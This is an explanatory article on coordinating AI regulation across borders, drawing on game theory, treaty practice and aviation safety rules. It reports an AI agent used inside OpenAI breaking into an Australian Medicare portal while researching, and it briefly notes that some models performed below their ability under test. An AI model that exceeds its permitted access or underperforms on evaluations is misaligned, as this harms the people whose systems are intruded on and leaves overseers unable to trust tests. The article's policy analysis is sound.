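# Coordinating AI regulation across borders, and the precedents from aviation, nuclear and climate agreements

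## What it means to coordinate AI rules across borders

Coordinating AI regulation across borders means making different governments' rules for artificial intelligence match, or at least making them compatible. It can range from two regulators sharing information about a faulty product to a treaty with inspectors. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* defines such co-operation as any formal or informal arrangement between countries to work together on designing, monitoring, enforcing or reviewing regulation. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy states.) The debate over AI is largely about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because few countries build them and nearly all use them.

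### Why one country's rule may not be enough

Most notable AI models come from two countries. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, lists 59 from the United States and 35 from China in 2025. The definition of "notable" is broad, since a model can qualify by being heavily cited or costing more than a million dollars to train, and fewer developers build the most advanced models. The gap in computing power is wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of the research group's data, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

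People use AI models almost everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of scientists, describes health, finance and education services that depend on the same few models, mostly American and Chinese, so a fault in one model can spread to every service that uses it. Most governments find these models hard to regulate in practice because the companies that make them are abroad, along with their engineers, records and often their computers.

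Australia met this problem in 2026, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) used internally at the US company OpenAI was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It wrote to the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. The government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister calling the data "not particularly sensitive".

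The harm was small, but the case shows the limits of national rules. The agent was internal, so a law about AI products on the Australian market would probably not have covered it. Criminal law might apply, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would consider charges. But ministers depended on OpenAI for the facts. AsiaOne reported that they were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the company briefed officials in late September. An American law requiring prompt warnings to foreign governments might have helped more, but Australia's parliament cannot pass one.

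Governments have other reasons to coordinate. Companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. Some governments lack the staff to examine a model. Incompatible standards split markets. Governments also hesitate to slow their own developers when they think rivals will not do the same, and clearer definitions will not solve that problem.

Coordination also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists lost sovereignty, slow talks between countries that want different things, and fewer chances to try different rules and compare them. Losing those comparisons matters more for AI than for an older industry, because the report finds little evidence so far on how well existing ways of managing AI risk work in practice. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that governments will fit their AI rules to their own security, economic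 and ethical priorities, as they do in finance and health care, so the aim should be different rules that still let AI services cross borders. That would address friction in trade but do little about two governments that each keep their rules weak for fear of falling behind the other.

### Forms of coordination, from loosest to tightest

The OECD distinguishes eleven forms of regulatory co-operation. ODI, a British non-profit that works on data policy, places them on a spectrum from talks, which are easy to hold but may change little, to joint rules and institutions, which remove the most friction for companies but get harder to agree on as more countries take part. Six of these forms cover most proposals for AI.

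| Form | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Endorse common aims without a legal duty | The OECD's AI Principles, with 47 adherents |
| Information exchange | Tell one another about risks and incidents | The World Organisation for Animal Health, whose 182 members report animal diseases |
| Common technical standards | Agree on how to build, test or measure something | The AI standards of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies |
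| Mutual recognition | Accept one another's tests or certificates | The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data, for chemical safety tests |
| Binding treaty | Take on duties under international law | The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer |
| International body with inspectors | Let outsiders check that they keep their word | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

Governments can coordinate in several ways at once. The OECD gives the example of air pollution, where states adopt international standards on their own initiative, sign bilateral memoranda on sharing data and take part in multilateral programmes.

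Shared principles, declarations and codes are soft law, which means states or companies endorse them without binding themselves legally. Soft law can still become part of statutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. Technical standards are also voluntary, but a law or contract can make them binding.

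Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's tests or certificates for its own market. One such scheme, for chemicals, spares manufacturers from repeating safety tests in each country and saves more than €309 million a year. The OECD calls it a rare case in which the benefits and costs of regulatory co-operation have been quantified, and there is little such evidence for the other forms.

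Copying the scheme for AI would mean that a model tested in London need not go through the same tests in Tokyo, but AI testing does not yet have settled, shared methods. Chemical testing does, which is why the OECD names it as a natural field for co-operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that scores on standard AI tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that models in some experiments have performed below their ability under test. A government that accepts a foreign certificate also accepts these weaknesses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which grades national systems, includes among its measures of readiness whether a country's accreditation body (the office that vouches for laboratories and certifiers) has joined the international recognition arrangements. This is a sensible check on who may test, but it does not assess the quality of the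 tests.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law once they have consented to it, usually by ratification. Whether an agreement is a treaty depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, not on its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that states often choose the word "declaration" because they want no legal duties, but it also cites the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty. Of the international AI instruments that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists, only the convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is binding.

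### An early map of possible bodies

Who would run any of this for AI? An early and systematic answer came from Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Four of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and a fifth was an OpenAI contractor, so the paper comes partly from companies that such bodies would oversee. They began with eight functions that someone might have to perform internationally, from supporting safety research to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped the functions into four possible institutions:

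- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. Its models are the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.
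- A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to advanced AI, much as the partnership Gavi widens access to vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers and computing power together, as CERN does for particle physics.

International bodies performed few of these functions in 2023. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly moved towards the Commission's role by setting up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

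The most useful part of the paper by Ho and colleagues is a grid that matches functions to problems. In their view, common standards help to harmonise regulation but do not by themselves help with rivalry between states, for which the grid lists monitoring and control over inputs. The right institution therefore depends on what stops governments from coordinating. A standards body may be enough if they merely do things differently, but if each suspects the others of cheating, they need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping to the agreement.

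International agreements differ in how intrusively they verify compliance. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force examine whether a country has adopted rules that meet their standards and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The IAEA uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Detecting and inspecting large data centres would be a partial counterpart for AI. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention, where negotiators failed to agree on verification.

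The paper also raises doubts about its proposals. Standards take a long time to set, and the range of AI that needs international control keeps changing, because a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and available to everyone. States also need a reason to join. The paper suggests rewarding members with access to AI or computing power, or barring AI imports from countries without certification, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that fall short of ICAO's requirements.

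Countries can coordinate AI rules by creating new international bodies, but they can also apply existing international law to AI, adapt existing organisations, or regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, presents these alternatives alongside the 49 proposals it counted for new bodies.

### Who does what

Treaties are negotiated by the executive branch. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can represent the state at every step of making a treaty without special papers, while most other negotiators need a document called full powers. If a treaty requires ratification, a leader's signature does not yet bind the country to it, but it does oblige the state, in good faith, not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

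Ratification is the formal act by which a state binds itself to a treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, warns against confusing ratification with the approval that a constitution may require at home. Parliament gives that approval first, and the state then declares its consent to the other parties. The interval between signature and ratification is meant to give a government time to win approval and pass the laws the treaty calls for. Many treaties also have a participation threshold, a clause that brings them into force only once enough states, or enough of certain key states, have joined. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states.

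Legislatures write the domestic law, and a treaty can leave them a lot of room. The Council of Europe's convention sets out its duties as principles for each party to carry out at home, and lets each party choose how to cover the private sector. Two parliaments could apply it in good faith and pass quite different laws. Regulators then have to turn phrases such as "adequate testing" into particular tests, standards bodies write the methods, and companies comply or fail to. Friction between countries can return at any of these stages. The OECD notes, based on Canada's co-operation with the United States, that even closely aligned rules cause trouble when the two sides enforce them differently.

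Some arrangements bypass the legislature. A memorandum of understanding needs no ratification, and governments sometimes exchange diplomatic notes partly to avoid a vote, according to the United Nations. These arrangements are fast, but no parliament has committed to providing the money or passing the laws they may require.

A legislature can also act without an international agreement. Regional law is made by one jurisdiction or group of states, such as California or the EU. It may still spread beyond that region, because companies apply it everywhere or other states copy it. When the rules are the EU's, this spread is called the Brussels effect.

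### Three questions, and the trouble with precedents

Much of the debate is about which mechanisms change what states and companies do, what individual national leaders achieve that their countries would not have done without them, and whether one region's law can become the rule worldwide.

Researchers can study international agreements in several ways, each with limits. Theory can show when a government has a reason to keep its promise and which clauses would strengthen that reason, though real governments may not reason that way. A case history can trace how an agreement came about, but it can't show what would have happened without the agreement. Statistical studies come closer to showing this by comparing many treaties, but the states that join a treaty are often those that would have behaved well without it. Studying AI agreements directly is the most relevant approach, but the record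 is short, and it is far easier to count signatures than to tell whether an agreement led anyone to build a safer model.

Arguments from precedent need particular care because the well-known treaties are a selected sample. The OECD's showcase of co-operation "in action" includes the eradication of smallpox, the rescue of the ozone layer and the clean-up of the Rhine, but no failures. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise pairs problems in AI with familiar models such as the IPCC and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Even if every famous success had included trade penalties for non-members, that would prove little without a count of the forgotten failures that also included them. *International AI Institutions* widens the sample somewhat by adding 24 seldom-discussed examples to 35 common ones, but the extra cases were chosen because they looked promising.

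The same review also warns that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much has changed: states now tend to extend existing norms and institutions instead of founding new ones, and the United States has shifted towards non-binding agreements. Billions of people already use AI every day, as Ho and colleagues point out, which was never true of nuclear material. The comparison with the IPCC is also strained, because one of its recent assessments had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse by comparison when Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023.

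## What theory predicts about agreements between states

Ho and colleagues matched international institutions to the obstacles that keep governments from coordinating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish these obstacles. It gives each outcome a payoff, a number representing how much a side values it. The first examples below use invented numbers.

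### Two kinds of problem

Suppose two states must each choose a format for reporting AI incidents. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if the formats match and nothing if they don't. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a coordination problem. Once both states use format X, either would reduce its payoff from 3 to 0 by switching alone, so the agreement is self-enforcing. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This problem has two equilibria, and negotiators only have to agree on one.

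Now suppose both states develop frontier AI, and each can either restrain itself or race.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had held back. A signed promise does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

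Inspection can change states' incentives. Suppose a state gains 1 by racing in breach of an agreement, inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and it then suffers a penalty *F*. Its expected penalty is *pF*, so restraint is the better choice when *pF* exceeds 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch more than half of all breaches, and with a penalty of 5, more than a fifth. A penalty below 1 does not deter racing even if detection is certain.

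States can also punish cheating in later rounds. A state that races today gets 1 more than it would by cooperating, but if its partner then races in every later round, it gets 1 each time instead of 3, so a patient state would rather keep the agreement. The threat only works if the partner can still respond after being cheated, which is doubtful for AI if a short lead could become permanent.

### Why large treaties tend to lose members

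When many states could join a treaty, some can stay out and still enjoy the benefits, which economists call free-riding. Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, modelled this in three steps. States first choose whether to join a treaty. The members then decide jointly whether to act, and the outsiders decide separately. Barrett assumed that members always keep their word, to see whether that would be enough.

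In a simple example, ten states can each pay 2.5 for an action that gives every state, including the one acting, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone loses 1.5 overall. If all ten act, each receives 10 and pays 2.5, so it gains 7.5. The table shows what happens to treaties of different sizes.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, because acting would lose them 0.5 each | 0 | No action |
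| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | Stable |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | A member leaves |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | A member leaves |

An agreement among three members is stable because if one leaves, the other two stop acting and the leaver loses its 0.5. With four members, one could leave and still get 3 without acting, because the other three would carry on. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 2.5 here.

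A treaty of all ten states can survive if outsiders face a penalty. The tenth state gains 1.5 by leaving (9 instead of 7.5), so a penalty of at least 1.5 cancels that gain. At exactly 1.5 the state is indifferent, and Barrett assumes that it joins.

Without a penalty, the treaty of three produces a total gain of 22.5 out of a possible 75. If the action cost 9.5 instead of 2.5, all ten states would join, because a group of nine would lose by acting, but their total gain would be only 5. Barrett concludes that a treaty without outside penalties can keep every country in only when there is little to gain from it. The result assumes identical states with very simple payoffs, and Barrett says that real states are not identical, but it is still a reason for caution about long lists of signatories.

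Threats to suspend a whole treaty if one state cheats are unlikely to deter cheating in a large group. Suppose one of ten states cheats, then makes amends by acting for a round while the other nine punish it by doing nothing. The nine would each get a payoff of 1 in that round, but they could each get 7.5 by forgiving the cheat at once. They would probably forgive, and the cheat knows this. In a group of three, the two punishers would each get 1 by punishing and only 0.5 by forgiving, so their threat is believable.

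Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties without sanctions. George Downs and colleagues replied that states keep them because the treaties require so little. Barrett suggests that getting states to comply may be a lesser problem than getting them to join, because under international law states are expected to keep the treaties they join but are not obliged to join any. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has trade measures against states that do not join, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had none.

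### Trade penalties and climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated how large such a penalty would have to be for climate policy, using a model of 15 countries and regions with data on their output, emissions and trade. In the model, club members commit to a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus ran it for four carbon prices and for tariffs from 0 to 10%.

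| Carbon price per ton of CO2 | Modelled result |
|---|---|
| Any, with no tariff | No region joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins at fairly low tariffs, of about 2% or more |
| $50 | Tariffs of 5% or more secure over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

With a carbon price of $25 and no tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off joining a club of rich countries than staying out, but with a 4% tariff on non-members, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining. Much of that gain would come from the tariffs it collected as a member. Members therefore profit from punishing outsiders, which gives them a reason to carry out the threat.

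That result depends on Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders would not retaliate. The proposal would change trade law to forbid retaliation, and he warns of the danger to the open trading system. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate.

Trade penalties also work poorly when few states have joined. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a Ruhr University Bochum lecture summarising Barrett's later work, describes a version in which members ban trade with non-members, which harms both sides. Suppose each lost trading partner reduces a state's payoff by 0.6 in the ten-state example. A state then gains by joining if at least six others have joined, but does better outside if only five have. The dilemma becomes a coordination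 problem in which either all states join or none do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, also find that linking trade to a shared benefit can, at best, turn the dilemma into a coordination problem. If the agreement took effect only once seven states had joined, no state would risk joining too early.

The $100 row is probably the most relevant for AI. The tariff costs an outsider the same however strict the club's rules are, but stricter rules cost more to obey. A modest trade measure might therefore get states to accept safety tests, but a state that expects a decisive advantage from its next model would pay the tariff. Unlike a tariff, a ban on foreign AI models would raise no revenue and would deprive the club's own companies of useful products.

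### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works well. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much teams mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

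The risk of disaster increases with enmity and, in most situations, with the number of teams. It decreases when skill counts for more than risk-taking. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, full enmity and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance to zero.

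More surprisingly, knowing about rivals' progress can make matters worse. If the two teams at full enmity can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. The paper also notes that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

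Governments would therefore want to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement without learning how close the rival is to the next breakthrough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses a similar difficulty in arms control, where too little openness leaves states unable to trust each other and too much exposes their military secrets. It cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this trade-off a primary cause of failed arms control.

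*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself too. In the earlier table, this means lowering the lone racer's payoff from 4 to, say, 2, because winning alone would probably end badly. Restraint by both is then an equilibrium, and verification only has to reassure a state that would rather not race, instead of deterring one that wants to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

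*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, states cut work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) to the bare minimum because that work slows them down. The paper defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". This formula has no term for a disaster that would hit both sides, so the result follows almost directly from how the paper defines security.

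A model behind a 2026 experiment shows how much turns on that one term. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely face three different situations, depending on how likely unsafe development is to end in disaster:

- Below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to develop unsafely.
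- Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both may develop safely or both unsafely, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to develop safely.

The percentages depend on the prizes in this particular game and don't measure the real risk of AI. The useful result is the change from one kind of problem to another.

Other recent models consider how a race develops over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety work can catch up. In its model, two firms race ahead of a safety level that rises at a steady rate, and the leader can pause to let safety or its rival catch up. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pausing. However, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast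 as the firms can, so better safety research alone may not end a race.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how much one of two rival blocs would improve its chance of winning a restarted race by being the first to break an existing agreement. The smaller that improvement, the more stable the agreement. This is a better standard for judging AI agreements than the number of members. In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation, but the model assumes that there will be a next round in which to punish a state that cheats.

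### Negotiating abroad and at home

All these models treat a state or company as a single decision-maker, and Nordhaus explicitly sets aside partisan and ideological motives. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) instead describes negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments but also need approval at home. That approval may be a formal legislative vote or the support of ministries, industries and voters. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is all the deals that would win this approval. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

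In a hypothetical negotiation, two states must agree on how strict AI rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. One legislature would accept anything from 2 to 5 and the other anything from 4 to 8, so the negotiators can settle between 4 and 5. If the first legislature will go no higher than 4, the deal has to be at 4. Its negotiator gains from having less freedom at home, and can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything stricter. If the limit falls to 3, no deal is possible, even if both leaders want one.

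An international agreement can also change politics at home. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil price rise towards the world level. Each government was divided over its own concession, and the bargain strengthened the officials who already wanted the policy.

Domestic opposition can also defeat an agreement that negotiators have already reached. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that failed for lack of support at home. The United States helped design the Kyoto Protocol but did not ratify it. Limits on AI development may face the same problem, because their costs would fall on a few large companies with good access to legislators, while the benefits would be spread across many countries.

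### Which AI rules are which

One can sort AI rules by asking whether a state would gain by breaking a rule that everyone else kept.

| Rule | Closest type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common test formats and incident categories | Coordination | A state that uses its own format mostly makes trouble for itself |
| Prompt reporting of incidents | Prisoner's dilemma | Each side benefits from others' reports but may prefer to hide its own failures |
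| Safety testing before release | Trust dilemma, or prisoner's dilemma in a close race | Testing takes time, which a rival can use |
| Limits on development | Prisoner's dilemma, unless states fear disaster enough | A lone racer may gain a large lead |

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, sorts the issues in much the same way. It treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Standard-setting is either pure coordination or a "battle of the sexes", in which both sides want to match but each prefers its own standard. Negotiating a standard can be slow, but neither side has much reason to break the agreement afterwards.

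The first two rows of the table are easy to confuse. Australia and the United States could agree on categories for AI incidents fairly easily, but a better reporting form would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach any sooner.

A serious objection to such sorting is that states disagree about the payoffs. Suppose that, in the 2026 experiment's game, one government puts the chance of disaster at 30% and the other at 70%. The first will develop unsafely whatever its rival does. The second would prefer mutual safety, but it expects the first to develop unsafely and so does the same. Verification would not help, because it would only confirm what the second government already expected. A shared scientific assessment might help if it raised the first government's estimate above 51.5%.

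States that disagree can still reach a deal. In one of Nordhaus's calculations, South Africa's ideal carbon price is $9, China's $14, the United States' $28 and the European Union's $38, yet every region prefers a weak climate club to none. Governments that disagree only about how strict AI rules should be could also settle on a low common standard. A government that sees no danger and expects to win the AI race has no such reason to compromise on limits, though it might still accept a common test format.

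Uncertainty can undermine coordination even among people with the same interests. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews laboratory experiments in which groups pay to avoid crossing a threshold that would bring everyone heavy losses. Groups that know where the threshold is can coordinate to avoid crossing it. When its location is uncertain, coordination collapses and groups almost always cross it, although they still cooperate more than groups with no threshold. An AI agreement can state an exact capability threshold, but governments would still be guessing where the danger begins.

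## How aviation got common safety rules

Almost every country follows the same basic safety rules for civil aircraft, and proposals for regulating AI often use aviation as a model. The rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body with 193 member states. Its founders disagreed about who should be allowed to fly where, but kept that dispute out of the safety treaty.

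### Safety in one treaty, routes in others

Two treaties on air travel existed by the Second World War, the Paris Convention of 1919 and the Havana Convention of 1928. In November 1944, delegates from 52 states met in Chicago to write a replacement. The United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), better known as the Chicago Convention, requires its members to leave both older treaties. It came into force in 1947, after 26 states ratified it.

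The Convention gives each state complete control of its own airspace, and airlines need a country's permission to run scheduled international services into it. Two separate agreements, drawn up in Chicago on the same day, covered airlines' rights to cross and serve other countries, and a state could join the Convention without accepting either. Pairs of governments still negotiate most routes. In a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe the resulting system as inconsistent and arguably too protectionist.

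Routes were harder to agree on than safety rules because a foreign airline that wins the right to land may take passengers from the national one. Many safety rules are closer to a pure coordination problem. Aircraft that cross borders need the same signals, charts and radio procedures on both sides, and a state that insisted on its own would mainly isolate its own airlines. But inspectors cost money, so a government can still be tempted to adopt the common rules without enforcing them.

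### How a standard takes effect

ICAO issues standards, which are mandatory in principle, and recommended practices, which states should try to follow. ICAO manages more than 12,000 of them, and a new one typically takes about two years:

1. ICAO takes up a problem. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* names accident investigations as one source of new topics.
2. Experts from governments and industry draft a rule. They sit on technical panels and are supposed to give independent advice, not represent their countries.
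3. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 specialists, reviews the draft, asks states and industry for comments and revises it.
4. ICAO's Council votes. The Council has 36 member states, and Article 90 of the Convention requires a two-thirds majority, which is 24 votes.
5. ICAO sends the standard to all its members. It takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of members object. That would now take 97 states.
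6. Each state changes its own rules to match or tells ICAO how they differ. Article 38 allows 60 days for this when ICAO amends a standard, and ICAO then informs every other member.

Governments that say nothing about a new standard are therefore treated as consenting to it. Amending the Convention itself is much harder, because at least two-thirds of the members must ratify the change, which currently means 129 states. Governments can accept the faster procedure for standards partly because Article 38 lets them opt out of individual standards. Panama wanted more protection, and signed the Convention on the understanding that the technical rules were only recommendations.

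A state can opt out of ICAO's standards and set lower ones at home, but it can't make other states accept them. Under Article 33, members must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum. If an aircraft falls short of an international standard, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft needs permission from each foreign country it enters.

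### Who makes states comply

ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an aircraft, but the Convention provides some penalties. Members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling in a dispute. The Assembly, where all members vote, must suspend the voting rights of a state in default. But states rarely bring disputes to ICAO, and the Council rarely decides them, according to the Microsoft chapter.

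ICAO relies more on audits, which it began about 25 years ago. Its auditors ask each country a standard set of questions about its aviation laws, inspectors, airports and accident investigations. Each unsatisfactory answer lowers the country's score, and ICAO publishes the results. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* covers 2022 to 2024 and finds that countries do worst at resolving known safety problems, with an average score of 57%. They average 63% on continuing surveillance of airlines and other licence holders. Scores for basic legislation are higher, so a country's laws don't reliably show how well it enforces them.

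An audit can also lead to help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

The strongest pressure comes from countries that control access to large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts countries in Category 1 if they meet ICAO standards and Category 2 if they don't. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the rating applies to a country's safety oversight, not to individual airlines. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes. Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023, after technical help from the FAA.

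The EU bans some airlines outright through its air safety list, which it created in 2005 after several foreign airlines had crashes that killed Europeans. Investigators found that poor oversight by the airlines and their national authorities was a common factor, according to Pierobon (2016). The European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) listed 129 banned airlines, 100 of them from 15 countries whose authorities provided inadequate oversight. By July 2026 the total had reached 154, according to Wood's *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means* (2026).

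The countries that do poorly in ICAO's audits tend to be the ones whose airlines the EU bans. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) reported that states which had failed to implement more than 75% of ICAO's standards and recommended practices had typically had their airlines banned from the EU.

These threats are believable because a government that keeps out an unsafe airline is protecting its own passengers.

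### Did audits and bans make flying safer?

Common safety rules probably helped reduce accidents, but the direct evidence is thin. ICAO found that countries' audit scores correlate with their accident rates, as Flight Safety Foundation reported after the auditors had covered 93% of member states. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) also found a statistical relationship between compliance with ICAO standards and fatalities, but fatalities were related to a country's wealth and population too. Rich countries can afford both more inspectors and newer aircraft, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in safety is due to oversight.

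The world average audit score rose from 61.70% in 2014 (Werfelman 2014, *Measures of Safety*) to 67.71% at the end of 2024 (ICAO working paper), although ICAO revised its questions during that period. A higher score does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

One of the officials who run the market restrictions told Flight Safety Foundation that the FAA's ratings had probably done more for international aviation safety than any other programme. The European Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) calls the EU list a strong incentive for other countries to improve. Both the official and the Commission were judging their own work, and independent studies that isolate the effect of ratings or bans on accidents are hard to find. Mexico's case is good evidence that losing market access can get a government to improve its oversight, but it does not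 show how many accidents this prevented.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Recognising foreign certificates can spread one regulator's mistake around the world. Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft and left part of the work to Boeing's employees. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's judgement.

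Article 33 offers little protection against such a failure, because it makes recognition depend on whether a country's requirements meet the minimum standards, not on how well its regulator applied them to a particular aircraft. Other countries were also unlikely to suspect the FAA, since it rated their regulators.

The Microsoft chapter notes that individual states had to ground the aircraft themselves. China did so the day after the second crash, the EU a day later and the United States a day after that. European regulators then did their own review of the redesigned aircraft before letting it fly again.

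Mutual recognition of AI tests would carry a similar risk. Other countries would depend mainly on American and Chinese regulators, so they would need the right to suspend recognition without waiting for the home regulator to admit a mistake. They would also need some experts of their own to judge when to use that right.

### A proposal to certify countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for AI that borrows from ICAO and from similar bodies for shipping and financial crime. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had adopted agreed minimum standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. The plan leaves out military AI, much as the Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft.

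In the version that they describe in most detail, national regulators would license:

- frontier models that take more than a set amount of computing to train
- the companies that train such models
- large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies

Certified countries would refuse imports of products with AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries. In the strongest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. This is a clever way to stop states from free-riding on one another's enforcement, because the restrictions would apply automatically and states would have to organise to avoid them. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if a few key markets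 left.

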